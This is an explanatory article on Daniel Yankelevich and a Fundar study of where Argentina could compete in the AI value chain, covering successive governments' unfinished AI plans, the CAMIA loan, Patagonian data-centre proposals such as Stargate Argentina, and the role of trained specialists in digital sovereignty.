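# Daniel Yankelevich on AI strategy and governance for Argentina

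## Yankelevich's career and Argentina's unfinished AI plans

Daniel Yankelevich is an Argentine computer scientist who co-founded the software consultancy Practia and now studies AI policy at Fundar, a think tank in Buenos Aires. He studies what a middle-income country can gain from artificial intelligence when it has programmers, researchers and software firms but no company that builds the largest models. He and four Fundar colleagues have described AI as a value chain that runs from building base models, to adapting them, to putting them into finished software. They ask which of those steps Argentina could take on, and what its government would have to do first. In his own name, Yankelevich has argued that digital sovereignty, a country's control over its digital technology, depends mainly on trained staff and local expertise.

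These ideas respond to Argentina's recent political history. Since 2018, three governments of different parties have declared AI important, but none has yet carried out a national plan for it.

### From ESLAI to Fundar

Yankelevich began programming at 15, with a Basic cartridge for an Atari 2600 and a ZX80 home computer that he had brought from England, according to Canal-AR's *La soberanía digital se da cuando tenés gente capacitada y experticia local*, a June 2026 summary of an interview with him. He earned his first degree at the Latin American School of Information Technology (ESLAI). Its founders wanted it to do for computing what the Balseiro Institute, a small and very selective school in Bariloche, does for Argentine physics. Carlos Menem, president from 1989 to 1999, closed ESLAI. Yankelevich had thus seen the state abandon one of its own training projects long before he wrote about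 AI plans that ended similarly.

He went on to a doctorate at the University of Pisa and postdoctoral work at North Carolina State University. He then returned to business as a founding partner and later chief executive of Practia, which grew to operate across Latin America and in Spain. Fundar's *Daniel Yankelevich* (2020), a staff biography last revised in January 2025, credits him with more than 35 technical publications and with advisory work for the science ministry and the Sadosky Foundation, which links computing research with industry. At the Sadosky Foundation he concentrated on technology transfer, which means getting research results into products and firms, and he addresses it in almost everything he has co-written on AI. He also directs the Data and Business programme at Torcuato Di Tella University.

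Yankelevich is principal researcher in the data area of Fundar, which Sebastián Ceria chairs. According to Canal-AR, he now spends most of his time on two projects: a network of Latin American AI specialists who live abroad, and a national survey of AI adoption.

### The 2025 article

*Oportunidades para la Argentina en la cadena de valor de la IA*, a journal article by Luvini, Juara and colleagues (2025), gives the fullest account of the ideas. Yankelevich is the last of its five authors. The others are Paula Luvini, an economist with a master's in data science; Juan Gabriel Juara, a sociologist; Juan O'Farrell, a political scientist who works on industrial planning; and Mariana Kunst, who coordinates Fundar's data area. No passage is credited to an individual author, so the article's claims belong to all five.

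They first reviewed the literature on AI value chains and drew up a simplified chain of their own. They then read the official AI strategies of Brazil (2021), Chile, Colombia and Uruguay (all 2024) to see which instruments and forms of governance these neighbours had chosen. Finally, they traced the Argentine history through official documents, academic work and seven interviews with informants from business, the research system and the public sector. Seven is a small number, and they do not name the interviewees, but most of the chronology is based on decrees, loan papers and calls for projects that anyone can check. The interviews matter mainly for explaining motives, such as why one government dropped another's plan, and those explanations call for some caution.

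The text, finished in January 2025, covers only the first year of Javier Milei's government, and some of its statements about that government need updating.

A foundation model, or base model, is a large model that its developers train on broad data and that others can adapt to many uses. One way to adapt it is fine-tuning, in which engineers adjust the parameters of an already trained model, the internal numbers that determine its output, to suit a specific task or sector. A hospital group might fine-tune a general language model on clinical records, for example. Luvini and colleagues concede that the line between building a base model and fine-tuning one is blurry. Experts do not agree on one definition of a base model, and some important Argentine models are small ones trained on large but not enormous amounts of data, so it can be hard to say whether they are new base models or adaptations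 of old ones.

### A plan in the last week

The government of Mauricio Macri (2015-2019) wrote Argentina's first national AI plan in 2018 and 2019, under the science secretariat. It did so partly because Macri wanted Argentina to join the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The decree that approved a national digital agenda in November 2018 mentioned OECD standards. Argentina also chaired the G20 that year, and the G20 countries adopted the OECD's principles on AI in 2019.

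The plan was thorough on paper. Its drafters looked at the strategies of Canada, France, South Korea, Japan, China and Finland. They set objectives, targets and indicators for skills, research, data, supercomputing, the use of AI in government and industry, effects on work, and ethics and regulation. They also consulted widely, but participants told Luvini and colleagues that the choice of what went into the final text looked random. A 2022 evaluation by Aguerre and Levy Daniel, which the five authors cite, records the same complaint from other participants. According to the evaluation, practically one person did both the writing and the coordination, and nobody had first asked what Argentina needed AI for or whom it should serve.

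The government also presented the plan late, on 6 December 2019, four days before it left office. The drafters reported requesting a line in the national budget, but the money never came. The article is slightly inconsistent about the plan's legal standing. The authors write in one passage that the government approved it on its last day, and in another that no administrative resolution backed it. Either way, the next government inherited a plan with no funds and no institution responsible for it.

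### CAMIA and the 35 million dollar loan

Alberto Fernández's government (2019-2023) kept the plan as a "reference document" and neither updated nor replaced it. Its chief of cabinet, Santiago Cafiero, told the Senate in 2020 that the plan had no administrative structure and no approved budget. Officials also said the pandemic had taken over the technology agenda. Former officials gave another reason, that the government considered AI strategic but preferred to include it in every sector's policy rather than have a single overarching plan. These explanations are compatible, but the last looks like a rationalisation, because the same government later sought a coordinating body.

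That body was to be the Argentine Multidisciplinary Centre for Artificial Intelligence (CAMIA). It grew out of an AI programme that the Secretariat of Strategic Affairs set up in November 2021. Its planners judged that Argentina had AI specialists but no recognised actor to coordinate them, and that little of their work reached companies. CAMIA would bring together experts in AI and in particular industries, help firms with concrete problems, and coordinate an agenda on regulation. After studying centres in Canada, Brazil, Uruguay and Chile, the planners recommended that CAMIA start inside an existing institution, with considerable autonomy, and that the private sector have seats on its board.

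To pay for this, the government applied in 2022 for a loan from the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB), which approved 35 million dollars on 9 June 2023. The loan was for the IDB's *Support Program for Knowledge Economy Exports*, whose project page lists three objectives: to train people for knowledge-based export industries, to increase cooperation between researchers and firms on AI, and to help companies sell abroad. CAMIA came under the second objective, along with calls for AI projects.

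One of those calls did open, in October 2023. The state research and innovation agency offered grants of up to 320 million pesos to consortia that would apply AI in logistics, mining, bioinformatics or agroindustry, and asked the winners to cover 20% of the total cost. It later extended the deadline to 20 December, ten days after Milei became president, but never awarded the money.

The Fernández government did more to address the risks of AI than to promote it. It published guidance on the use of AI in the national administration, started a programme on transparency and personal data that diagnosed problems without offering remedies, and took an active part in UNESCO's forums. It did not set up an interministerial group to design a comprehensive strategy until September 2023, and the group first met on 9 November, a month before the handover. Luvini and colleagues attribute these delays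 partly to a lack of agreement inside the government in its first years, which seems fair. The loan arrived six months before the end of the term, which left very little time to build an institution with it.

### Milei: data centres and no rules

Milei's government talked a great deal about AI but did not take up the 2019 plan, CAMIA or the open call. The president met the heads of the largest American technology companies, and he and his advisers spoke of making Argentina a global AI hub. Luvini and colleagues identify two pillars in this approach: foreign investment in data centres and a promise of deregulation. The promise puzzled them because Argentina had no AI regulation to remove. They concluded that it amounted to not passing any regulation, at a time when members of Congress had introduced more than 25 bills.

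By January 2025 the authors could find no concrete data centre project and no deregulation proposal. Many multinationals attended the government's AI Week in December 2024, but the public research system was conspicuously absent. The event's most tangible measure was a prize of 5,000 dollars plus computing time on Clementina, a state supercomputer. The authors also argue that cuts to universities and research were weakening the base any AI policy would depend on.

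They conclude that each government ignored or contradicted its predecessor and then failed to carry out its own policy. The failures to carry out policy deserve as much attention as the reversals. Changes of government explain why Fernández dropped Macri's plan, but not why Macri's officials finished it in their last week or why Fernández's took until 2023 to secure funds.

### Why the OECD lists a strategy and the authors do not

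Several international publications nevertheless credit Argentina with a complete national AI strategy, relying on the OECD, whose policy database has an entry for the 2019 plan. The OECD's public-innovation observatory also hosts a copy on its site under the name *Argentina National AI Strategy* (2021). Luvini and colleagues found no copy on any official Argentine site, so they left their own country out of the comparison of Latin American strategies.

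Their case is that the plan had no budget and no administrative resolution, that it appeared in a government's last week, that the next government did not continue it, and that no one has published an update or any account of whether the state met the targets. The missing budget is the weakest of these points because, by their own reading, none of the four neighbouring strategies states an explicit budget either, and Uruguay had yet to settle who would govern its strategy. Argentina stands out because no institution has been responsible for the plan since December 2019. In Chile, by contrast, the science ministry coordinates the policy with 14 ministries and other bodies, every action has a responsible office, and officials check progress every six months.

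The OECD's entry for the *Plan Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* is evidence only that a government once wrote a plan. It gives no budget figure and records that nobody has evaluated the initiative. Whether Argentina abandoned a strategy or never really had one is partly a question of wording, but the 2019 document does not guide policy today.

### What changed after January 2025

The Milei government has since moved somewhat closer to planning. In October 2025 it issued general science guidelines, Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Lineamientos Estratégicos en Innovación, Ciencia y Tecnología (2025-2027)* (2025), which list AI as one of four cross-cutting technologies meant to serve agroindustry, energy and mining, the knowledge economy, and health. This listing falls far short of an AI strategy. The guidelines put into practice a science plan that Congress passed in 2023, under Fernández, so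 the government has broken less completely with past science policy in general than the article suggests it has with past AI policy. They have also had some effect on public bodies. A 2026 work plan from CONICET (2026), the national research council, includes a review of its own capacities against the guidelines and a new advisory commission on AI and data science.

The government seems to have known that it lacked a strategy, since in September 2025 it sought consultants to help write one. The Jefatura de Gabinete de Ministros' notice, *Invitación a Presentar Expresiones de Interés*, asked for strategic guidelines and an institutional and legal framework for promoting AI. Firms had until 26 September to respond, and the fee was to come from a different IDB loan. The reference to a legal framework is hard to reconcile with the promise not to regulate, unless the officials meant only rules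 for public institutions.

As far as the public record shows, no national AI plan had come out of this by early December 2026. In June, Liotti (2026) counted three disruptive initiatives from Milei in two weeks, all of them legally and ethically contentious, in *La IA de Milei, entre el juego de poderes y el futuro democrático*. Rules for the state's own use of AI have also appeared piece by piece, including a prompt-writing guide for civil servants and a control guide from the government's internal audit office, reported by Bertolotti in *Nación aprobó una guía de control para regular la Inteligencia Artificial*. But in September, La Nación was still calling for a broad debate and a "política de Estado", the Argentine term for a policy meant to outlast any one government, in its editorial *La Argentina, ante los dilemas que genera la IA* (2026).

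Milei himself has not changed his position. He told the US Chamber of Commerce in Washington that his government would leave AI free of regulation, according to an Associated Press report from around the start of November, relayed by Neto (2026) in *Argentina quer transformar-se num paraíso fiscal para a IA*. At the time, his government was waiting for the Senate to approve a tax cut for very large investments, including data centres. In the same report, a senior official admitted anonymously that the stance against regulation makes it harder to create a legal framework.

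The loan remained in place after the government that requested it left office. When the five authors finished writing, the state had spent none of it and announced nothing about it. That same month, though, the IDB posted a general procurement notice for the programme, and its project page later added an amended loan contract (November 2025) and a call for expressions of interest (February 2026). In July 2025 the bank also approved a 400,000 dollar grant, *Support in the implementation and evaluation of reforms to facilitate foreign trade*, partly to help Argentina's innovation secretariat run the programme. The bank lists the loan as in implementation, which indicates little about how much money has been paid out, and the project page gives no disbursement figure. The programme's stated objectives still include cooperation between researchers and firms on AI but don't mention a national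 centre, and nobody has set up CAMIA.

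## Where Argentina could compete in AI

Luvini and colleagues use a value chain to judge which parts of the AI business Argentine firms and researchers could enter. A value chain is the sequence of activities that takes a product from its first inputs to the final customer. Economists draw such chains to find out which skills each stage needs, where the bottlenecks are and how the participants create value.

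Other researchers had already proposed several value chains for AI. A 2023 version by Härlin and colleagues has six links, starting with computing infrastructure and cloud platforms and ending with specialised services. Luvini and colleagues reduce the chain to three links: base models, adaptation and integration. They treat infrastructure as one of four necessary conditions outside the chain, along with good data, skilled people, and research and development.

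### Base models, adaptation and integration

Work on base models includes training foundation models and inventing new neural network designs and training techniques. It requires top AI specialists, very large datasets, a lot of computing power and close ties to scientific research. Only a few companies in the world can do it at market scale, though the five authors think research institutions in Argentina, Chile and Brazil can contribute experimentally.

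Engineers can adapt an existing model to a purpose by fine-tuning it, fitting it to a particular body of documents or, if the model is small, retraining it for one sector. One of the article's examples is a model that proposes combinations of agrochemicals from agronomic data. The datasets can be smaller than for a base model, but they have to include good data from the sector. Adaptation also takes much less computing power, though it still requires hardware meant for AI. The staff need to understand both AI and the sector, and people who do are hard to find.

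Integration means building unmodified models into finished software. The product might be a text or image editor, or a tool that sends questions to several models and combines the answers. Its developers need technical training but not expertise in AI or the customer's industry, and they don't need large datasets or advanced computing.

If a clinic's booking software forwards patients' messages to a commercial model and displays the replies, that is integration. Training a model on clinical records to classify diagnoses is adaptation, and it requires the records, the right to use them and doctors who can tell when the model is wrong. Developers also commonly leave the model unchanged but let it search the hospital's documents before it answers. This could be either integration or adaptation under the article's definitions, because fitting a model to a body of documents counts as adaptation,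 but integration leaves the model as it is.

Latam-GPT is harder to classify. Chile's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) coordinates this language model with institutions across Latin America. Its purpose, to provide a general model with knowledge of the region, suggests a base model, but its developers made it by further training Llama 3.1, an open model from the American company Meta, on regional text. That makes it adaptation in the article's terms, although on a larger scale and for a broader purpose than any of the article's own examples. It also suggests that a group of middle-income countries can have a general model of their own without paying to train one from scratch, the most expensive part of the work.

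Luvini and colleagues suggest that the amount of computation used in training could help with borderline cases, and they mention a European legal limit of 10^24 operations. The EU's AI Act actually sets the threshold at 10^25, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk. The threshold wasn't meant to separate new models from adapted ones, so it can't show which kind Latam-GPT is.

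### What upgrading would mean

The authors conclude that Argentina already has companies in adaptation and integration but none in base models. They don't name the companies, so the first claim is hard to check. They do report that the state research and innovation agency funded AI projects by 82 companies and individual developers between 2016 and 2022. This shows there was activity, but not how many projects became products or how many did more than call someone else's model.

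Their argument about base models is stronger. They recognise the reasons for building a national one, such as privacy, security and better Latin American Spanish, but reply that very few firms have the resources to compete. Figures that the government itself cites support this. According to the Foreign Ministry's *Argentina como hub de inteligencia artificial*, which presents the country as a future AI hub, private investment in AI in the United States reached 109.1 billion dollars in 2024. Worldwide, investors put about 101 billion dollars into AI start-ups that year, nearly a third of it into companies with foundation models.

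DeepSeek, a Chinese company, seemed to weaken this argument as the five authors were finishing. Observers estimated that it had built its V3 model with far fewer resources than competitors spent on similar models, which raised the possibility that smaller players could enter. Luvini and colleagues answered in a footnote that the evidence was still insufficient and that base models continued to require large investments. Their caution was reasonable, because the cost of about 5.6 million dollars in DeepSeek's technical report covered only V3's final training run. It left out earlier research and experiments, and a newcomer would have to pay for such work too. DeepSeek also lets anyone download the model's parameters, which makes adaptation cheaper for an Argentine firm, whether or not it makes base models easier to build.

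The authors want Argentina to upgrade, which means moving from simpler to more complex links of a value chain. They expect the more complex links to offer more value and potentially have a greater effect on jobs, productivity and exports. This is plausible, but they never measure it. The best evidence they cite is a 2024 study by Berg and colleagues, which found that some stages of AI production pay very badly even for a developing country, while others pay very well even for a rich one. But the study divides the chain differently. It treats collecting and preparing data as a stage, and that work is not one of the article's three links. So the study cannot show that adaptation earns Argentina more than integration does.

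For most Argentine firms, upgrading would mean moving from integration to adaptation. Competitors can easily copy an application for farmers built on an unmodified American model, but it is harder to copy one whose model has been tuned on years of local field data. This advantage may not last, since general models keep improving and may eventually do the specialised task well enough without tuning. The data and the knowledge of local farming would probably keep their value longer than the tuned model.

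### Why a data centre is not enough

Milei's government has instead concentrated on data centres, the large buildings full of servers where companies train and run AI models. Luvini and colleagues argue that the public debate should move from whether to have data centres to the terms on which Argentina accepts them. Argentine firms and research groups can rent computing power over the internet, and Luvini and colleagues say the price is the same wherever the servers are. If so, a data centre in Patagonia does not in itself make Argentine firms more productive or give them more computing power than they could already get.

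The benefit to the country therefore depends on what the state obtains in return. The paper lists four matters to examine. One is tax, because data centres bring in substantial direct revenue only if they pay tax on the value of their property and computing equipment. The state should also check whether the electricity system can bear the extra demand, and set specific environmental rules, above all on water and energy efficiency. It should also secure agreements under which investors train people in Argentina and buy locally any components local industry can make. Malaysia, Singapore and Chile have all sought such commitments on training or research.

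The premise about equal cost is too simple. The authors give no prices, and location can matter when an application needs a very fast response or when the law requires sensitive records to stay in the country. A foreign supplier can also cut off a customer. These are good reasons to have some computing capacity in Argentina, but a modest data centre or a public supercomputer could provide it. They don't justify a tax break for an enormous facility with no duty to serve Argentine users.

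The authors say that promoting only data centres targets one of the segments of the AI chain with the least added value. (This is hard to square with their own scheme, which treats infrastructure as a condition and not a link in the chain.) They argue that Argentina should be more than a supplier of a cold climate, water and light regulation for AI, just as its engineers, know-how, training and innovation make it more than a supplier of uranium in nuclear energy. The comparison makes the choice clear, but they don't develop the warning it contains. Argentina's nuclear expertise took decades of continuous state support, and by their own account its AI policy has lacked that continuity.

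They are more enthusiastic about nuclear power for data centres, especially from small modular reactors, which are much smaller than conventional ones and which manufacturers hope to build largely in factories. The government announced a nuclear plan for this purpose in December 2024, but had published no official document or details when they finished writing. They call pairing nuclear power with data centres promising but acknowledge that it won't help in the short term. The developers who have come forward since then mostly plan to use gas, wind or solar power.

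### The government's case and Stargate Argentina

The government has made two different arguments for a hub. The Foreign Ministry paper lists skilled people first among Argentina's advantages, followed by the education and science system, knowledge-based companies, digital infrastructure and energy. This list is close to the conditions in the 2025 article. The pitch to investors relies much more on natural advantages and tax incentives. Lanzi (2026) reports in *El potencial de los data centers* that the government wants to use the country's climate and energy to attract investments worth billions through the "Súper RIGI", an extension of its incentive regime for large investments (RIGI).

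The case for building data centres in Patagonia is a serious one. The region has cheap space far from large cities, a cool climate, strong winds and the Vaca Muerta shale formation, which could supply gas to power stations. Communities elsewhere are increasingly hostile to data centres. More than a hundred in the United States have rejected them, according to Perfil's *Argentinos* (2026), an opinion article on how much of the promised money would stay in Argentina. A first successful project might also attract others, as officials in the Patagonian province of Neuquén hope. If private investors pay for the buildings, the state can in principle spend its money on other things.

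The most prominent project is Stargate Argentina, which OpenAI and the local company Sur Energy announced on 10 October 2025, two weeks before the midterm elections. They spoke of a data centre in Patagonia with up to 500 megawatts (MW) of capacity and up to 25 billion dollars of investment, but had signed only a letter of intent. OpenAI did not plan to put in any money, as Buenos Aires Times' *OpenAI inks 'intent' but holds back cash* (2025) pointed out within a week. Sur Energy's co-founder, Emiliano Kargieman, said that investment funds would pay for the project and that OpenAI would buy the computing power. A draft resolution in Congress, Cámara de Diputados' *Proyecto de Resolución* (2025), requested full details from the government.

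Kargieman had hoped to start building Stargate Argentina in 2026 and to begin operating it in early 2027. But in May 2026 the Economy Ministry acknowledged that nobody had submitted the project to RIGI, according to Buenos Aires Times' *Chau GPT?* (2026). By then the regime had 17 approved projects and 23 under evaluation. In August Kargieman was still working with Neuquén to find a site and waiting for OpenAI to sign the definitive contract, Leila Miller reported for Reuters in September 2026. Construction had not begun by then, eleven months after the project was announced.

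Other developers have since proposed plans. Miller found several at an early stage, and in November the Associated Press added details on some of them in *Argentina’s Milei pitches a regulation-free AI haven* (ABC News, 2026).

| Project | Announced size | Power | Still missing in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Argentina, Patagonia | Up to 500 MW, up to 25 billion dollars | Clean energy | Site and definitive contract |
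| Pampa Energía, Neuquén | Up to 500 MW, after a pilot of 20 to 40 MW | Vaca Muerta gas | A developer |
| Green Capital, Chubut | 300 MW at first, 3 billion dollars | Its own wind and solar farms | Investors and a customer |
| FlexDomes, Neuquén | 120 MW at first, 1.4 billion dollars | Vaca Muerta energy | Investors |
| Free trade zone, Bahía Blanca | 30 MW at first | Supply from Pampa Energía | Final investment agreements |

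The list partly answers the 2025 article's complaint that there were no concrete projects. There are now companies, places and prices, and in Bahía Blanca the company that runs the free trade zone has begun to build a technology park. But Argentina still has only small data centres, concentrated in Buenos Aires. Tax is not the only obstacle. Patagonia has poor connections, and the communications agency said only in July that it intended to create a second landing station for fibre-optic cables. Some investors may also wait for the 2027 presidential election. One organiser has postponed a tour of Patagonian sites for interested companies three times, and told Miller that the companies would feel more comfortable if Milei were re-elected. An incentive law cannot easily remove this doubt, because investors worry about whether the next government will keep the law.

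If the projects go ahead, the authors' questions about terms become urgent. The proposed Súper RIGI would cut corporate income tax from 25% to 15% for projects of at least a billion dollars in AI and other emerging industries. According to the Associated Press, it would not require companies to reserve computing power for local use or to disclose how much energy and water they consume. Electricity looks more manageable, at least for Green Capital, which wants to avoid the national grid. Kargieman has said Stargate would use a closed water circuit, which would reduce consumption considerably, but outsiders would have trouble checking such promises without disclosure rules.

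Employment offers a rough test of the claim about low added value. Kargieman expects the project to employ thousands of construction workers but only around 100 permanent staff, mainly in maintenance. If the full 25 billion dollars were invested, that would be about 250 million dollars per permanent job. He says direct jobs are not the reason to build it. The figure supports the view that hosting computers would, without further commitments, do little to move Argentine workers into more complex AI work. It doesn't prove that data centres are a bad investment, because tax revenue and sales of Argentine energy could still make the project worthwhile.

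### What the neighbours have planned

Luvini and colleagues read four neighbouring countries' strategies, of which Chile's is the most specific about who does what. Colombia's also sets out mechanisms for monitoring and evaluation. Brazil's 2021 strategy divides governance between the science ministry, the ministry's network and EMBRAPII, an organisation that funds industrial research, but does not describe specific roles or how to check progress. Uruguay had not yet decided how governance would work, and its digital government agency, Agesic, led the drafting.

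The countries differ more on infrastructure. Only Chile has concrete measures: a study of supercomputing with the development bank CAF, and a national data centre plan under which it expects up to 4 billion dollars of investment by 2028. Uruguay promises to design an infrastructure plan for AI but names no specific measures, and Brazil covers the subject in its digital government strategy instead. The authors report nothing concrete for Colombia.

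National strategies only partly explain where companies build data centres. Google is building a large one in Uruguay even though the country's plan is vague, and Amazon is going ahead with one in Chile. Global Voices' *The human cost of the data center push in Latin America* (2026) counts 66 data centres in Chile, 42 in Argentina and 10 in Uruguay, but these counts can mislead because one of the very large new centres may have more capacity than dozens of small ones.

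The authors found that none of the four has an explicit budget, but for Brazil this is true only of the 2021 strategy they chose. In July 2024, six months before they finished writing, the Brazilian government presented an AI plan for 2024 to 2028 with proposed spending of about 23 billion reais, roughly 4 billion dollars at the time. The plan included money for a powerful supercomputer, so Brazil was also more serious about infrastructure than that strategy suggests. A spending plan does not guarantee that the money will arrive, as Argentina's unused IDB loan showed. Even so, Brazil's plan weakens the excuse that Argentina's 2019 plan was no worse funded than its neighbours' strategies.

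CENIA's Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA) offers a broader comparison, combining 76 indicators on enabling factors such as infrastructure and talent, on research and adoption, and on governance. In the 2024 edition, which Luvini and colleagues used, Argentina came fourth of 19 countries, behind Chile, Brazil and Uruguay. That is respectable for a country without a working strategy, and probably owes much to people and institutions that earlier governments paid for. Luvini and colleagues want Argentina to become a regional leader, but that is a modest goal by world standards. According to a 2025 study by Vargas and Muente that they cite, even the Latin American countries best able to adopt AI are far behind globally, ahead only of their counterparts in Africa.

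## Skilled people, research and data as the basis of digital sovereignty

Yankelevich told Canal-AR in June 2026 that a country has real digital sovereignty when it has trained people and local expertise. "Without that, the rest is no use at all," he added. By "the rest" he presumably meant the things governments tend to buy when they want sovereignty, such as data centres or a national language model. This went further than the 2025 article, which lists both infrastructure and skilled people among its four necessary conditions.

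Expertise is clearly necessary for digital sovereignty, since a supercomputer is wasted on a country where nobody knows how to use it. But expertise is probably not enough, because trained people cannot force a foreign company to keep selling them computing power.

### Owning the technology or understanding it

A 2026 bill in the Cámara de Diputados, the *Ley Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial Soberana* (National Sovereign AI Law), emphasizes ownership far more. It defines technological sovereignty as the national state's capacity to govern and control the data, computing, models and strategic knowledge that autonomy requires. The state would own a national computing platform and could not transfer its ownership, control or management to foreign or private parties. Public projects would get priority access to the platform, followed by universities and research institutes, then small Argentine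 technology firms. Everyone else would pay market prices.

The bill would also fund postgraduate scholarships and technical courses of three to twelve months. Anyone with a full scholarship would have to work for at least three years in Argentine research institutions, public bodies or technology companies. To bring specialists home, the bill offers special visas and competitive salaries. A national fund would receive at least 0.15% of the state's total spending each year, but the bill forbids using it for current expenditure, which normally includes salaries. The fund could pay for a data centre or a scholarship, but lecturers' salaries would probably still depend on the ordinary university budget.

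The economist Cecilia Rikap gives reasons to doubt that expertise is enough. In *Teoría de la dependencia digital*, Rikap (2026) compares AI to a cake with three essential ingredients: advanced statistical algorithms, data, and digital infrastructure, especially processing power. She adds that models improve with use, whereas ordinary machines wear out, so users all over the world work unpaid for the models' owners. By this reasoning, a country full of excellent programmers is still dependent if they rely on foreign models, and it strengthens its suppliers by using them. Rikap overstates this mechanism, because a model in service does not normally retrain itself on each conversation. Its developer decides whether to use customers' data for later training, and a customer with good lawyers and engineers can often refuse. Her main point, that programmers cannot make up for missing processors,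 still stands.

Rikap also responds to Milei's July 2024 claim that Argentina could become one of the world's four AI hubs, partly because so many young Argentines write software, mostly for clients who pay them abroad. She credits their talent to public support for computing since the middle of the last century, but argues that their work and training do not prepare them to produce frontier AI. This is a useful correction to any definition of sovereignty that relies on "trained people", because it matters what they have trained for. It weakens the 2025 article less, because the article mainly recommends that Argentine firms adapt existing models. But a programmer who builds web shops for customers in Texas may lack both the AI skills and the knowledge of a local industry that adaptation requires.

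### What expertise can secure when the technology is foreign

Local experts can tell whether a foreign tool works in their country. Luvini and colleagues give the example of a system that predicts who will be in trouble during a snowstorm. If it was trained on another country's data, nobody should use it in Patagonia without local data and adjustments. An agency with no expert might buy it anyway and not discover the fault until winter.

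Experts can also make it easier to leave a supplier by keeping data in formats that other systems can read and by insisting on contracts that allow switching. Open models give them more options, because they can download one, adapt it and run it on any suitable machine.

Latam-GPT, itself adapted from an open model, shows both the value and the limits of local skills and data. Its team developed the first version for Amazon's cloud, according to Space Daily. The model cost only 550,000 dollars, most of it from the development bank CAF and CENIA's own resources. Latin America contributed the people and more than eight terabytes of training data. The team plans to train later versions on a supercomputer at the University of Tarapacá in northern Chile. The team's knowledge makes that move possible, but it also needs the supercomputer. Without machines of their own, the same engineers could only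 choose between foreign clouds. That might be good enough for a software firm, but it is much less acceptable for a tax office or a public hospital network.

Yankelevich is probably right that Argentina should build expertise first, because a government with money can rent computers within weeks, while a good research group takes many years to form. But "no use at all" is too strong, and so is any suggestion that expertise alone would protect Argentina from losing access.

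### Why cuts do little visible harm at first

If people matter most, the central question is their supply, which Luvini and colleagues divide into stock and flow. The stock is the experts Argentina has now in companies, universities and the state, and the flow is the new ones it trains each year. Today's AI projects draw on the stock, so they can continue for some time after a government cuts the budgets that fund training. Students already enrolled still graduate, and firms keep hiring. The shortage appears later, when smaller groups of graduates arrive and older specialists have retired or emigrated.

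Private education would not easily fill the gap, because many of the technical lecturers at private universities, and even at vocational institutes, studied at the national universities. Cutting research also makes teaching worse, even if the number of students stays the same, because lecturers keep up with a fast-changing subject through research centres.

An invented example shows the delay. Suppose a country has 10,000 AI specialists. Each year 8% leave the field or the country and 800 graduates replace them, so the total stays constant. A degree takes five years. In the first scenario, the government halves admissions at the start of year 1, and the number of graduates drops to 400 a year from year 6. In the second, admissions stay the same, but lower salaries immediately raise the share of specialists who leave each year from 8% to 10%. Each year's total is the previous year's total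 minus those who leave plus the new graduates.

| Invented scenario | Specialists at the start | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the admissions | 10,000 | 10,000 | 8,300 |
| More departures | 10,000 | 9,200 | 8,700 |
| Both | 10,000 | 9,200 | 7,100 |

In the first scenario, a president could cut admissions and serve a full four-year term before the number of specialists began to fall, so the next government would get the blame. If that government restored admissions in year 6, the total would still fall until the end of year 10, because the larger classes would need five years to graduate. If nobody restored them, the total would eventually settle at 5,000.

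The five authors call the government's policy the "destruction of stock", a phrase that combines two different effects. Cuts to teaching reduce the flow of new specialists, while low salaries can immediately drive away existing ones. A researcher who leaves the research council for an Argentine bank is a third case, because the country keeps the specialist but may lose a teacher.

The logic is sound, but the argument includes no figures for how many specialists Argentina has, how many it trains or how many leave. Without those numbers, nobody can tell whether the shortage is three years away or fifteen. The argument also depends on firms wanting roughly the same skills in the future, which is far from certain when AI tools already do part of a programmer's work. This uncertainty seems a better reason to change what universities teach than to teach fewer people.

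### The research money and the case for cutting it

Public funding for AI was small even before Milei. Between 2016 and 2022 the state research and innovation agency gave 17 academic centres a total of 320 million pesos for AI-related work, besides its support for the 82 companies and developers. CONICET, the national research council, received the most, followed by universities including those of Litoral and Buenos Aires.

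Inflation makes the total of 320 million pesos almost meaningless. At official exchange rates, it would have been worth about 21 million dollars if the agency had paid it all in 2016, but only about 2.5 million if paid in 2022. By October 2023, a single consortium could request up to that same amount in the call that the agency never awarded. Even the highest estimate is about 3 million dollars a year, shared among 17 centres.

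Luvini and colleagues report that by January 2025 this support had fallen from little to nothing because the government had paralysed the agency. They also report tighter budgets at CONICET and the national universities, and pay cuts for researchers and lecturers, but do not say how large these were. Budgets tightened partly because the government extended the 2023 budget into 2024 and again into 2025, while prices more than doubled during 2024 alone. Any sum that officials did not raise lost over half its value within a year.

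The government's main defence is that it had to eliminate the budget deficit. When Milei vetoed a law to increase university funding in October 2024, he objected that Congress had not said where the money would come from. Officials also argued that universities should accept closer audits of their spending. Congress passed another funding law in 2025 and overrode Milei's veto, but the government suspended the increases until Congress identified a source of money.

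A state that cannot pay its bills cannot protect every budget, and saying that the harm from cuts will take years to appear does not prove that it will come. Luvini and colleagues concede that research grants may be inefficient, and they count the recipients without assessing what the projects achieved. But the funding for AI was far too small to matter to the deficit. The government calls AI a priority, and it could have kept the best of these grants and closed the rest. Luvini and colleagues found that it had proposed no replacement.

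### Bringing researchers, firms and emigrants together

Luvini and colleagues also describe a problem that more money would not solve. Argentine computing researchers tend to write academic papers because papers count for more than products or solutions to social problems when they compete for posts and scarce grants. Luvini and colleagues want to encourage applied research by changing CONICET's incentives and regulations, as well as the structure of benefits and salaries. They do not say how much a patent or a working product should count relative to a journal article, and most of the disagreement would be about that. If CONICET rewarded sales too heavily, it could weaken the basic research that keeps its teachers up to date.

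They also propose a reference centre to lead the work of getting research into companies, and see a role for intermediary bodies like the Sadosky Foundation. The centre would connect networks of researchers in Argentina and abroad, and hire the best specialists. CAMIA, which the previous government planned, had similar aims. In Chile, CENIA does this job and also trains people. Chile has also built advanced laboratories with foreign partners such as the French computing institute Inria.

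The proposal is sensible, but if the new centre hired the best specialists away from the universities, fewer of them would be left to train new ones. Joint appointments that kept its staff teaching would reduce this problem, but the centre would still need salaries that could compete with those of foreign employers, and the proposal includes no budget.

Yankelevich's project, the Latin American AI Diaspora Network, is meant for specialists who have left the region but want to contribute to its development. Canal-AR reports that it aims for critical mass and influence as a bloc, but gives no launch date, membership figures or programme of work, so it is too early to judge the network.

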